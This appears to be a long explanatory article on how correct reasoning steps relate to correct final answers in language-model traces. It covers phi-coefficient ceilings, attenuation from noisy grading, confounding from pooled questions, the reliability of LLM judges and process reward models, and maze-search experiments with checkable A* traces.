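Errors at different steps are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then had them keep a running total as new words arrived one per turn, without writing out any reasoning. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 dropped further, and it dropped more when they planted more errors. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect.

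The error rate may also rise with the length of the trace. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes a linear increase, and its data suggest about 0.1 percentage points per step. If the rate starts at 1%, it reaches 11% by step 100. The chance of 100 correct steps is then about 0.2%, compared with 37% if the rate stays at 1%.

If $p$ is the step accuracy that a grader reports and errors cluster in a few traces, $p^N$ underestimates the share of $N$-step traces that are valid. A trace is invalid after its first error, so further errors in it lower step accuracy without making any more traces invalid. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* argues that assuming independence gives an upper bound on success, since an error that makes the next step harder can only reduce the chance of success. That argument does not hold when $p$ is the reported step accuracy.

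Average step accuracy doesn't determine how many traces are valid. Suppose it is 95% across a large set of 20-step traces. If every trace has exactly one wrong step, none is valid. If errors are independent, 36% are valid. If one trace in ten has half its steps wrong and the others are perfect, 90% are valid.

### How often wrong steps lead to right answers

The model's other assumption, that one wrong step always ruins the answer, is also false. A model may repair its mistake, for example. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives a formula for a model that revises its answer in rounds. Let $K$ be the chance that it keeps a right answer and $F$ the chance that it fixes a wrong one. Accuracy after round $t$ is then:

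$$P_t = P_{t-1}K + (1 - P_{t-1})F$$

With $K$ = 0.95 and $F$ = 0.40, an initial accuracy of 36% rises to 60% after one round and approaches 89% after many. The formula assumes that the model sees only its latest answer. In a long trace, the model can also see its earlier mistakes, so the formula fits imperfectly.

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recover from failures in their reasoning. They had GPT-4o check 15,282 responses from 15 small models for seven kinds of failure, such as invalid inferences and skipped steps. When it found none, 96% to 99% of the answers were right. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reasoning models were right in 40.8% of the responses with a failure, and ordinary models in 17.8%. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, the ordinary models were right more often, at 24.5% against 11.1%.

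These recovery rates are rough, because GPT-4o had the reference answer when it checked for failures. One of the failures on its list was a "lucky guess", which by definition occurs only when the answer is right.

Early mistakes seem to lower final accuracy substantially. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) studied a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and had it answer from its first reasoning step alone. When that early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower on average. The drop was 43% on the questions hardest for the model and 33% on the easiest, so some of the drop remains when the questions are of similar difficulty.

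Errors can also cancel out. *Faith and Fate* (2023) uses the term "restoration error" for a step that reaches the right value by a wrong computation, such as 34 + 4 = 40 in the pens problem. In its tests on multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the right answers had at least one error in the working. The paper suggests the models had memorized common products from their training data.

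*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) later looked for restoration errors and found them only on questions the model had probably seen in training. This fits the memorization explanation and suggests that restoration errors may be rare on new questions.

Some errors are harmless because the answer doesn't depend on them. When the answer is right after a harmless error, it looks as if the AI corrected the error. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) therefore ruled out these cases by putting wrong numbers only into calculations that the answer needed. The researchers also checked by hand that carrying each error forward would give a wrong answer. Harmless errors could be common in long traces. If only 10 of the 20 steps in the simple model affect the answer, 60% of answers are right but only 36% of traces are valid.

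Finally, a model can write invalid steps but guess the right answer directly from the question, which Lee and Hockenmaier describe as "shortcut reasoning". With four answer options, even a random guess after every invalid trace would raise accuracy from 36% to 52%.

### The phi coefficient and its ceiling

The phi coefficient is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether a trace is valid and whether its answer is right. Take 1,000 traces that fall into the four cells as follows:

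| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Invalid trace | 350 | 50 | 400 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Let $a$ and $b$ be the counts in the top row, from left to right, and $c$ and $d$ the counts in the row below. Then:

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{600 \times 50 - 0 \times 350}{\sqrt{600 \times 400 \times 950 \times 50}} = 0.28$$

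No valid trace in the table has a wrong answer, yet the correlation is only 0.28. It is low because there are 400 invalid traces but only 50 wrong answers, so at least 350 invalid traces have right answers. With these totals, 0.28 is the highest possible phi. According to a statistics guide hosted by VCU (Virginia Commonwealth University), phi can reach 1 only when the two variables have equal totals.

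If $V$ is the share of valid traces, $A$ is the share of right answers, and $V$ is no larger than $A$, the ceiling is:

$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{V(1-A)}{A(1-V)}}$$

If the grading is perfect and the reference answers are correct, phi always equals this ceiling, because a trace that is valid in the full sense can't end in a wrong answer. Phi then depends only on $V$ and $A$, so it gives no information beyond them. The formula gives a phi of 0.81 for the 237 physics traces that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, mainly because the number of invalid traces (107) was close to the number of wrong answers (83).

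Each way of reaching a right answer through wrong steps lowers the maximum possible correlation between step accuracy and correct answers. In the table below, every trace has 20 steps, and each step is independently correct with probability $p = 0.95$, so 36% of traces are valid in every row.

| Assumption | Right answers | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| Every step affects the answer | 36% | 1 |
| The model guesses among four options after an invalid trace | 52% | 0.72 |
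| Only 10 of the 20 steps affect the answer | 60% | 0.61 |
| The model repairs 40% of invalid traces | 62% | 0.59 |

Phi can also change even when the link between steps and answers stays the same. Suppose that valid traces always give the right answer and invalid ones do so half the time. If 90% of traces are valid, phi is 0.69, but if 10% are valid, it is 0.30. A difference in phi between two models, or between an easy benchmark and a hard one, may therefore reflect only different shares of valid traces and right answers.

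High answer accuracy also lowers the maximum possible phi. If a model gets 99% of answers right and 80% of its traces are valid, phi can't exceed 0.20. *Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table*, which discusses phi's use in genetics, concludes that phi is not a well-behaved measure of effect size.

### Noise in the grading

So far the labels have been perfect, but graders make mistakes, and random mistakes pull a correlation towards zero. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect, called attenuation, in 1904. It depends on each measure's reliability, which is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences and not from error:

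$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{steps}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{answers}}}$$

Suppose the true correlation is 0.8. Final answers are easy to check, so let the reliability of their grades be 0.98, and let the reliability of the step grades be 0.5. The observed correlation is then $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.98} = 0.56$.

A decent grader can have a reliability of only 0.5. If half the traces are valid, a grader who labels 85% of them correctly has a reliability of about 0.5. Two such graders who make their mistakes independently would agree on about 75% of the traces.

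Collecting more samples doesn't remove this kind of bias, as Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) stress in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*. Grading 10,000 traces with the same grader would give a more precise estimate of 0.56, but it wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 0.8.

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root reverses the formula and turns 0.56 back into 0.8. But the reliabilities are estimates, and the correction is unstable. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* tested it in a simulation with values typical of psychology experiments. The true correlation was 0.80, and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no real correlation can exceed 1. A corrected correlation is therefore worth reporting only alongside the observed one.

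Attenuation also depends on the grader's mistakes being unrelated to the answer. Saccenti and colleagues show that errors shared by two measurements create a correlation of their own. Suppose an LLM judge sees the reference answer and passes half of the 350 invalid traces with right answers in the example above. The valid row becomes 775 right and 0 wrong answers, the invalid row becomes 175 right and 50 wrong, and phi rises from 0.28 to 0.43. The judge's 175 mistakes make the steps look more closely tied to the answers than they are.

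Valid traces should never have wrong answers, so the cell for valid traces with wrong answers is a partial check on the grading. If a grader mislabels a random 10% of the 1,000 traces, about 5 will appear there. But an empty cell doesn't prove that the grading is accurate, because the lenient judge also leaves it empty.

### Mixing easy and hard questions

Pooling different questions can produce a correlation from nothing. Suppose that on easy questions 90% of traces are valid and 95% of answers are right, while on hard questions the figures are 30% and 40%. Within each group, validity and correctness are unrelated. "Valid" here has to mean only that a grader found no wrong step, because such a trace can still give a wrong answer, for instance by leaving out a case. With 1,000 traces from each group, the counts are:

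| | Easy | Hard | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, right | 855 | 120 | 975 |
| Valid, wrong | 45 | 180 | 225 |
| Invalid, right | 95 | 280 | 375 |
| Invalid, wrong | 5 | 420 | 425 |
| Phi | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

Whether or not the trace is valid, 95% of answers to the easy questions are right and 40% of answers to the hard ones are. In the pooled data, 81% of valid traces have right answers but only 47% of invalid ones do. Difficulty explains this whole difference, because most valid traces come from easy questions. Someone who saw only the pooled data might wrongly conclude that better steps lead to better answers.

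Pooling responses to different questions can also hide a relationship. Across all their language models and benchmarks, Nyandwi and colleagues found that responses in which the model corrected itself were right 12.4 percentage points more often than the others. To compare responses to the same question, they also had the small model Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times. In this comparison, responses with self-correction in the model's thinking mode were right 26.7 points more often. Responses that expressed doubt were right 13.9 points less often in the pooled data, but within a question, doubt had almost no relationship with correctness. The comparison with the pooled data is rough because the within-question figures come from one model and one benchmark. Still, one would expect this pattern if models correct themselves and express doubt more often on hard questions.

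Feng and colleagues used a similar design to study abandoned attempts, with 16 traces per question. For each trace, they subtracted the question's average from both the step measure and the correctness of the answer (1 or 0), then correlated the differences. If a model gets a question right in 12 of 16 traces, a right answer counts as +0.25 and a wrong one as -0.75.

Feng and colleagues left out questions where all 16 answers were right or all were wrong, because a correlation can't be calculated when every answer has the same outcome. Their results therefore cover only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. For a model that answers nearly everything correctly, there may be few such questions, and the results may be weak evidence about the right answers it gives most of the time.

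Pooling results from several models can mislead in the same way, because a stronger model may produce both more valid traces and more right answers. Feng and colleagues therefore calculated correlations for each model separately, then looked for patterns that held across models.

### What a study has to report

A significance test doesn't solve these problems, because its result depends on the number of traces as well as the strength of the relationship. The usual test for a four-cell table, the chi-squared test, uses the statistic $\chi^2 = n\phi^2$, where $n$ is the number of traces. The result is significant at the usual 5% level if the statistic exceeds 3.84. A phi of 0.05 gives 2.5 with 1,000 traces and 25 with 10,000, so it is significant only in the larger sample. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) applies the test to small models and concludes that trace accuracy and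 answer accuracy are independent. But a non-significant result shows only that the data are compatible with independence, and they may also be compatible with a weak relationship.

Success at predicting wrong answers also doesn't show that the steps are correct. Xu, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, collected five responses to each question and predicted whether the most common answer was wrong. They raised the average F1 score by 5.1 points when they checked whether the five traces contradicted one another as well as counting how many answers agreed. F1 combines the share of wrong answers that a method catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. So traces contain some information about correctness that the answers alone do not. But the method doesn't grade any steps, and five traces that share a mistake would not contradict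 one another about it.

To show how closely correct steps go with correct answers, a study has to report:

- **All four cells.** The counts let a reader calculate phi, its ceiling and any other measure. They need to come with the rule that turned step marks into a verdict on each trace, since a different rule can move many traces from one row to the other.
- **Both conditional probabilities.** One is the share of valid traces that have right answers, and the other is the share of right answers that have valid traces. In the table of 1,000 traces, these are 100% and 63%. Someone who has checked the steps and wants to know whether to trust the answer needs the 100%. Someone who has seen only a right answer and wants to know whether the reasoning is sound needs the 63%.
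- **Results within each question.** These require several traces per question from the same model. The study should also state how many questions it left out because every answer was right or every answer was wrong.
- **The reliability of the graders.** A second, independent grader can mark a sample of the traces, and the phi between the two sets of labels estimates the reliability. If both graders tend to miss the same errors, the estimate will be too high. The error rates should be separate for traces with right and wrong answers, and the study should say whether the graders saw the reference answer.

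## How far the graders can be trusted

Correcting a correlation for grading mistakes requires knowing how often graders make them. To measure this, Yeadon and colleagues labelled their 237 physics traces as carefully as they could, using both people and AI models. They then tested how well eight language models graded the same traces when given the right answer and when not.

### Labelling the physics traces

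The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 problems that are hard even for the best models. Yeadon and colleagues kept physics questions that need several steps of reasoning and have one exact answer, and dropped any that were ill-posed. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question for the remaining 79. The prompt asked for numbered steps with one operation in each, so the solutions are much shorter and tidier than the free-form reasoning of a model like DeepSeek-R1. Solutions with errors typically had 10 to 12 steps.

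Labellers counted a step as an error if it contained a false statement about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's earlier reasoning. They marked the earliest such step, even if the model later corrected it or never used it. They did not count a missing justification or an abandoned approach as an error, but they did count any false statement made while trying that approach.

In a pilot, six annotators independently labelled the same 18 traces. The table shows how often pairs of them agreed.

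| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93% |
| Does the trace contain an error? | 86% |
| Which step is the first error? | 43% |
| Which step is it, give or take one? | 64% |

The annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, which is common in long traces. Their answers to the second question are enough to judge whether a trace is valid. Scores that depend on the position of the first error, such as the share of steps before it, are based on much less reliable labels.

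For the main study, Yeadon and colleagues produced two independent sets of labels. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 argued against its labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after replying and seeing a fresh set of labels from GPT-5.5. The lead author then settled disagreements between the physicists and the models without knowing which side had proposed which label. The two sides agreed on whether the answer was correct for 95.6% of the traces they both labelled, and on whether there was an error for 79.3%. When both found an error, they chose the same step 51.4% of the time, against about 15% expected by chance.

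This procedure is careful but not fully independent of the models under study, because GPT-5.5 had written a third of the traces it helped to label. The labellers also had the reference answers, which Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge could make subtle errors easier to miss when a trace's final answer is right.

### A phi of 0.81

The final labels give this four-cell table:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
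|---|---|---|
| No error in the trace | 130 | 0 |
| Error in the trace | 24 | 83 |

The paper doesn't report a phi coefficient, but it can be calculated from the counts:

$$\phi = \frac{130 \times 83 - 0 \times 24}{\sqrt{130 \times 107 \times 154 \times 83}} = 0.81$$

This is a strong correlation, but part of it follows from the definition of an error. The last numbered step of each trace states the answer, so a trace with a wrong answer contains an error even if every earlier step is correct. The annotation rules allowed a label for wrong answers with no clearly locatable error, but no trace received it. A study that graded only the steps before the conclusion might find some wrong answers that follow error-free steps. If 10 of the 83 wrong answers did, phi would be 0.70.

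Phi also depends on which errors count. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 errors in traces with right answers by the part they played in the solution:

- Eight were in an abandoned line of reasoning, or the model corrected them before concluding.
- Seven were in side remarks that the question didn't require.
- Seven were mistakes in calculation that didn't change the requested result. In one, the model put the same wrong factor into two halves of a calculation, where it cancelled out.
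- Two undermined the argument for the answer.

One of the last two traces was about a violin with a mute on its bridge. Part of the question was whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

If only those two traces counted as invalid among the right answers, phi would be 0.98. The same 237 traces can therefore support either the claim that about one in six right answers follows flawed reasoning or the claim that almost none do, although two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

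Less careful labels would have given a lower phi. If each side marked errors in about 45% of traces, the same share as in the final labels, their 79.3% agreement corresponds to a reliability of about 0.58. The attenuation formula then predicts a phi of about 0.6 for a study with labels from only one side, even if the true value was 0.81. This assumes that the two sides were equally reliable and that their mistakes were unrelated to the answers.

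### Showing a grader the right answer

Most benchmarks come with reference answers, so it's natural to give them to the grader. Yeadon and colleagues tested the effect by having eight models look for errors in each trace, first with only the problem and the trace, then with the reference answer as well. They told the models that the answer was known to be correct, and warned them that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

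The table shows averages over the eight graders. The last two rows are approximate because they were calculated from other averages in the paper.

| | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean traces passed | 65.5% | 75.7% |
| Errors caught when the answer was wrong | 65% | 95% |
| Errors caught when the answer was right | 52% | 44% |

Giving graders the answer raised their error detection rate by 29.9 percentage points on traces with wrong answers. On traces that had an error but reached the right answer, the rate fell by 8.3 points. That fall may be due to chance, since there were only 24 such traces and the true effect could be anything from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0.

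The difference arises because, when a trace's answer doesn't match the reference, a grader can tell there is a mistake somewhere without reading any steps. But the grader can't tell from a matching answer whether the steps are correct.

Yeadon and colleagues compared the graders with a rule that ignores the steps and flags a trace only if its answer is wrong. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed traces flagged and the share of clean traces passed. Guessing would score 0.5. The rule scored 0.888, even though it misses all 24 errors in traces with right answers. The graders averaged 0.637 without the answer and 0.796 with it.

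This has a direct effect on any correlation between steps and answers. Applying the average rates in the table to the 237 traces gives these values of phi:

| Source of the verdicts on the steps | Phi |
|---|---|
| The final labels | 0.81 |
| Average grader without the answer | about 0.26 |
| Average grader with the answer | about 0.65 |
| The rule that checks only the answer | 1 |

When the graders don't have the answer, their random mistakes pull phi far below its true value. Giving them the answer moves phi closer to 0.81, but mostly because their verdicts now partly copy the variable they are compared with. The rule copies that variable completely, so it would give a phi of 1 for any set of traces with both right and wrong answers, even if every right answer came from wrong steps.

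Among traces with right answers, the graders could barely tell clean reasoning from flawed reasoning. Their balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the answer and 0.597 with it. These traces matter most for deciding whether right answers come with right steps.

Having the answer also helped graders detect that a trace contained an error more than it helped them locate the error. They identified the correct first error in 26% of flawed traces without the answer and 38% with it. With the answer, they also flagged a step after the true first error more often (35% of cases, up from 21%), which would inflate a score based on the share of steps before the first error.

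### Swapping in a false answer

The comparison so far is between different traces, and those with wrong answers may contain more obvious errors. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept each trace the same and changed only the answer labelled correct in the prompt. They tested seven of the eight graders this way.

In one test, graders were told that the wrong answer in each of 82 traces was correct. The share of traces they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a grader without the answer had found the exact first error. Graders passed the trace in 98 of those cases when given the false answer, compared with 2 when given the true one.

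The reverse test used 50 clean traces with right answers. When the prompt presented another model's wrong answer to the same question as correct, the share of traces flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the grader flagged a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than the conclusion. Someone reading those verdicts would think the grader had found a specific mistake in the physics.

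Stronger graders were also misled by a false answer. Claude Fable 5 was the best of the eight graders when given no answer, but the share of flawed traces it flagged fell from 83% to 19% when it was given a false one. The graders had some reason to rely on the answer, because the prompt told them it was correct, and a trace that agrees with a reliable answer is less likely to contain an error. But their verdicts then mix evidence from the steps with evidence from the final answer, and a study of step accuracy needs only the evidence from the steps.

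False reference answers also occur naturally. Yeadon and colleagues found faulty ones in 16 of 99 questions. If a model solves such a question correctly, the benchmark marks its answer wrong, and a grader who trusts the reference is likely to find an imaginary error in its steps. The trace then counts as invalid with a wrong answer, which makes valid steps and correct answers look more closely linked than they are.

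Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in an earlier study, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, in which models marked 1,151 answers to school and university physics questions. Official solutions made the marks more accurate and false solutions made them less accurate, but the models still ranked the answers in much the same order as human markers did. A grader who is equally harsh on every answer can leave the ranking unchanged. The bias in the trace experiments damages a correlation more because it depends on whether the answer matches.

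Graders don't always follow the reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to simple factual questions with wrong ones and told judges to grade against them. Many judges ignored the wrong answers and relied on what they had learned in training. On one set of science questions, the share of GPT-4o's verdicts that were correct according to the given reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Judges may follow the reference more when they can't work out the answer themselves, as with hard physics problems, but GPT-5's result suggests that some newer models follow it even when it contradicts what they learned in training.

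One possible compromise is to have the grader give a verdict before it sees the answer, then let it revise. Yeadon and colleagues got their best result for locating errors this way, at 42%. But after seeing the answer, graders withdrew some correct flags on traces with right answers. Of the traces they had first passed, they then flagged 94% of those with wrong answers, but only 18% of those with right answers that contained errors. The first verdict is therefore better for measuring a correlation, provided the grader is accurate enough without the answer. Fable 5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.844 in that condition, but DeepSeek V4 Flash had only 0.525 because it flagged nearly every trace.

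### ProcessBench and the reward models it tested

Interest in testing step graders grew after December 2024, when Zheng, Zhang and colleagues published *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems with the first error marked. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Three annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked each solution, and up to two more joined if the three disagreed.

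ProcessBench dropped about 30% of solutions because no three of the five annotators agreed on them. The annotators hesitated so much over the hard problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions. Among the solutions that were kept, the first three annotators agreed on only 48% of the flawed ones from the hardest set. Graders may score better on ProcessBench than on ordinary traces because the most disputed cases are missing.

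For each set of problems, the researchers chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. The table shows how many of the solutions with right answers contained an error, and the phi calculated from the counts.

| Problems | Right answers with an error | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 0.97 |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 0.83 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 0.72 |
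| Omni-MATH (mostly olympiad level) | 51.8% | 0.56 |

The values of phi are upper limits in one respect, because the researchers discarded every solution with a wrong answer and no marked error, though these were less than 1% of the total. The values also depend on the equal split between right and wrong answers, which none of the models would produce on its own.

The rise in errors with difficulty is still clear, and it held for all twelve models. But ProcessBench annotators could count a missing justification as an error, whereas the physics labellers could not. The newer models in the physics study, which made errors in the steps behind 16% of their right answers, therefore don't necessarily reason three times as carefully as the older models did on Omni-MATH.

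ProcessBench was built mainly to test graders, which had to identify the first error in a solution or mark the solution as error-free. The F1 score combines the share of flawed solutions in which a grader finds the first error with the share of error-free solutions it passes, and is low if either share is low. OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted as a judge, scored 87.9. The best process reward model scored 56.5, and the three that relied most directly on Monte Carlo labels scored between 26.6 and 31.5.

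Monte Carlo labels depend on the final answer, so reward models trained on them may miss errors that don't make that answer wrong. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have the right answer but contain an error. Most of the models caught fewer than half of the errors.

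Two of their models allow a closer comparison because they started from the same language model and differed mainly in their training data. The table shows how often each one found the error. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published totals.

| Training labels | MATH, wrong answer | MATH, right answer | Omni-MATH, wrong answer | Omni-MATH, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
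| Monte Carlo | 21% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Human | 48% | 50% | 31% | 28% |

The model trained on human labels found errors about equally often whether the answer was right or wrong, while the model trained on Monte Carlo labels found far fewer when the answer was right. Neither was given a reference answer, so training labels alone can bias a grader toward missing errors when the answer is right.

In another sign of the same shift, Zhang and colleagues found that four of the public reward models they examined gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, and a solution's lowest score often decides its rank, so these models were largely checking answers. To address this, the researchers trained only on solutions where Monte Carlo labels and an LLM judge agreed on where the error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, and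 the larger of the resulting models scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, the highest for a reward model at the time.

Later benchmarks found that many reward models are also too lenient. In *PRMBench*, most of the open models tended to mark steps as correct, and some did worse than random guessing. ReasonEval, which scores validity and redundancy separately, was among those that gave flawed solutions scores too close to those of correct ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) attributes this leniency partly to the training data, because even a failed solution usually has several correct steps before its first error. A model trained mostly on steps labelled "correct" learns to favour that label. *PRIME* (2026) tests whether graders reject a solution whose right answer doesn't follow from its derivation.

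### DeepSeek-R1 as a grader

DeepSeek-R1 has itself served as a grader. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict whether each step a language model writes is correct, based on the model's internal activity. To provide labels for training and testing the network, R1 received the problem, the steps and the right answer, and marked each step as correct or incorrect.

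To check these marks, the researchers compared them with existing human labels from PRM800K and had people mark about 1,000 more steps without reading R1's reasoning. The last column of the table shows how many steps were correct. Except for PRM800K, these figures are based on R1's marks.

| Task | Steps checked | Agreement with people | Share of correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K (competition mathematics) | 17,067 | 95% | 73% (human labels, full dataset) |
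| ProofNet (university-level proofs) | 193 | 87% | 82-91% |
| Planning trips, meetings and calendars | 305 | 91-96% | 41-67% |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 313 | 96% | 81-83% |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 245 | 99% | 89-92% |

Agreement is high throughout, but it should be compared with the last column, because a grader that passed every step would be right as often as the steps are. On the planning tasks that would be about half the time, so R1's agreement of over 90% is good evidence that it can find errors. On ProofNet, passing every step might do about as well as R1 did. Overall agreement also doesn't show how many of the wrong steps R1 caught, or whether it missed more of them when the final answer was right.

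The grading prompt makes such a difference likely, because R1's instructions were to report errors that "would prevent the student from reaching the correct solution". By that standard, a harmless slip in a trace with a right answer isn't an error, so R1 could reasonably have passed nearly all of the 24 flawed traces with right answers in the physics study. The standard may work for choosing promising steps, but it would raise any measured correlation between step accuracy and answer accuracy.

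R1 did much worse on harder material. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the problems were open-ended, such as proofs, so a grader could not just compare answers. Experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and judged 58% correct, counting any step that built on an earlier mistake as wrong.

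R1's balanced accuracy on these steps was 68.9%, and GPT-5's was 86.5%. These figures and another score in the paper imply that R1 passed about 90% of the correct steps but caught only 48% of the wrong ones, while GPT-5 passed about 94% and caught 79%. The weakest graders passed almost every step. The reward model that had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on the same task here.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B graded much better when it reasoned for longer, but a majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts hardly helped. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking steps is sequential, so more time on each step helps more than additional quick verdicts. A majority vote among repeated runs of an LLM judge therefore doesn't guarantee reliability, since the runs can keep missing the same errors.

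A grader with R1's error rates would report a step accuracy of about 74% for these solutions, compared with the experts' 58%, mostly because it would pass wrong steps. Solutions with the most wrong steps would gain the most, which would make good and bad reasoning look more alike. The experts marked more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps correct, but they found no wrong steps in only 4 of its 72 solutions.

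## Experiments with traces that a program can check

Grading mistakes are easier to avoid when a program can check every step. This requires problems with a formal structure and traces in a fixed format. Three papers co-written by Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, study such tasks: finding paths through mazes, solving artificial word problems and answering questions about short texts. The researchers trained small models for each task, so they could control what the training traces contained.

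All three papers conclude that correct steps and correct answers are only loosely connected. Much of the evidence they stress is the share of right answers that had invalid traces. That share alone does not measure the correlation between the two, and the evidence from the full counts is more mixed.

### Searching a maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the search algorithm A* solving it, and the resulting path. A* keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and gives each cell $n$ a score:

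$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g$ is the number of moves from the start, and $h$ is the number of moves to the goal if there were no walls. A* repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score off the list, "closes" it and adds its free neighbours to the list, until it closes the goal. The trace records each action. If the start is at (1, 1), the goal is at (3, 1) and the only other free cells nearby are (2, 1) and (1, 2), it looks like this:

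> 1. create 1 1 c0 c2
> 2. close 1 1 c0 c2
> 3. create 2 1 c1 c1
> 4. create 1 2 c1 c3
> 5. close 2 1 c1 c1
> 6. create 3 1 c2 c0
> 7. close 3 1 c2 c0

The first two numbers in each line are the cell's position, and the last two are $g$ and $h$.

The checker replays the trace and keeps its own open list. Among other things, it rejects a trace if a line is malformed, if the model never closes the goal, or if the model's final path doesn't match the trace. It also rejects a trace if the model creates a wall cell, creates a cell that isn't next to the one it last closed, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list.

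A trace is therefore valid if it follows the rules of A*, which is a stricter standard than having no false lines. If a model left out line 3 but still closed (2, 1) in line 5, the checker would reject the trace, even though every remaining line is true of the maze and the path is correct.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained two models of about 380 million parameters from random starting values, using only mazes as training data. One was trained on mazes without loops, and the other on mazes with randomly placed walls, which can contain loops. They tested both on 1,000 mazes of each of five types, most of them unlike the training mazes.

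After the loop-free model trained on 500,000 mazes, 97.7% of its correct paths on familiar mazes had valid traces. The paper also reports 51.8% for the longest problems, but that figure comes from a model trained on only 50,000 mazes and should be compared with the same model's 87.9% on problems within its training range.

These percentages leave out the wrong paths. The appendix gives the share of all traces without errors, which is enough to calculate approximate counts for all 5,000 test mazes:

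| Model | Valid, right | Valid, wrong | Invalid, right | Invalid, wrong | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | 2,042 | 88 | 130 | 2,740 | 0.91 |
| Random-wall | 1,933 | 53 | 303 | 2,711 | 0.86 |

In these counts, at least 95% of valid traces ended in a correct path, compared with 10% or fewer of invalid ones. Trace validity therefore predicts correctness very well here, although Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that it "is not a reliable predictor of solution correctness".

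But phi is higher than it might otherwise be because the counts pool easy and hard mazes, including two types on which the loop-free model almost always failed. For the random-wall model on random-wall mazes alone, the published figures only show that phi was between 0.69 and 0.81.

The other feature is the rule about mismatched paths. In about 8% of the loop-free model's traces and 7% of the random-wall model's, the model followed A* correctly but then output a different path. If these traces counted as valid and all their paths were wrong, the pooled values of phi would be 0.76 and 0.72. The mismatches also show that a model can write out a correct search and then not use its result.

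### Training on traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then paired each training maze with the trace of a different maze but kept the correct path for the original. A model trained this way learns to write traces that look like A* searches but are unrelated to the problem. None of its traces passed the checker. The table shows how often each model found a correct path.

| Test mazes | Loop-free model, correct traces | Loop-free model, swapped traces | Random-wall model, correct traces | Random-wall model, swapped traces |
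|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free (Wilson) | 79.9% | 83.3% | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Loop-free (Kruskal) | 83.1% | 85.0% | 44.6% | 51.0% |
| Loop-free (depth-first) | 54.0% | 52.6% | 19.9% | 29.0% |
| Caves | 0.2% | 11.7% | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Random walls | 0.0% | 0.2% | 56.2% | 89.1% |

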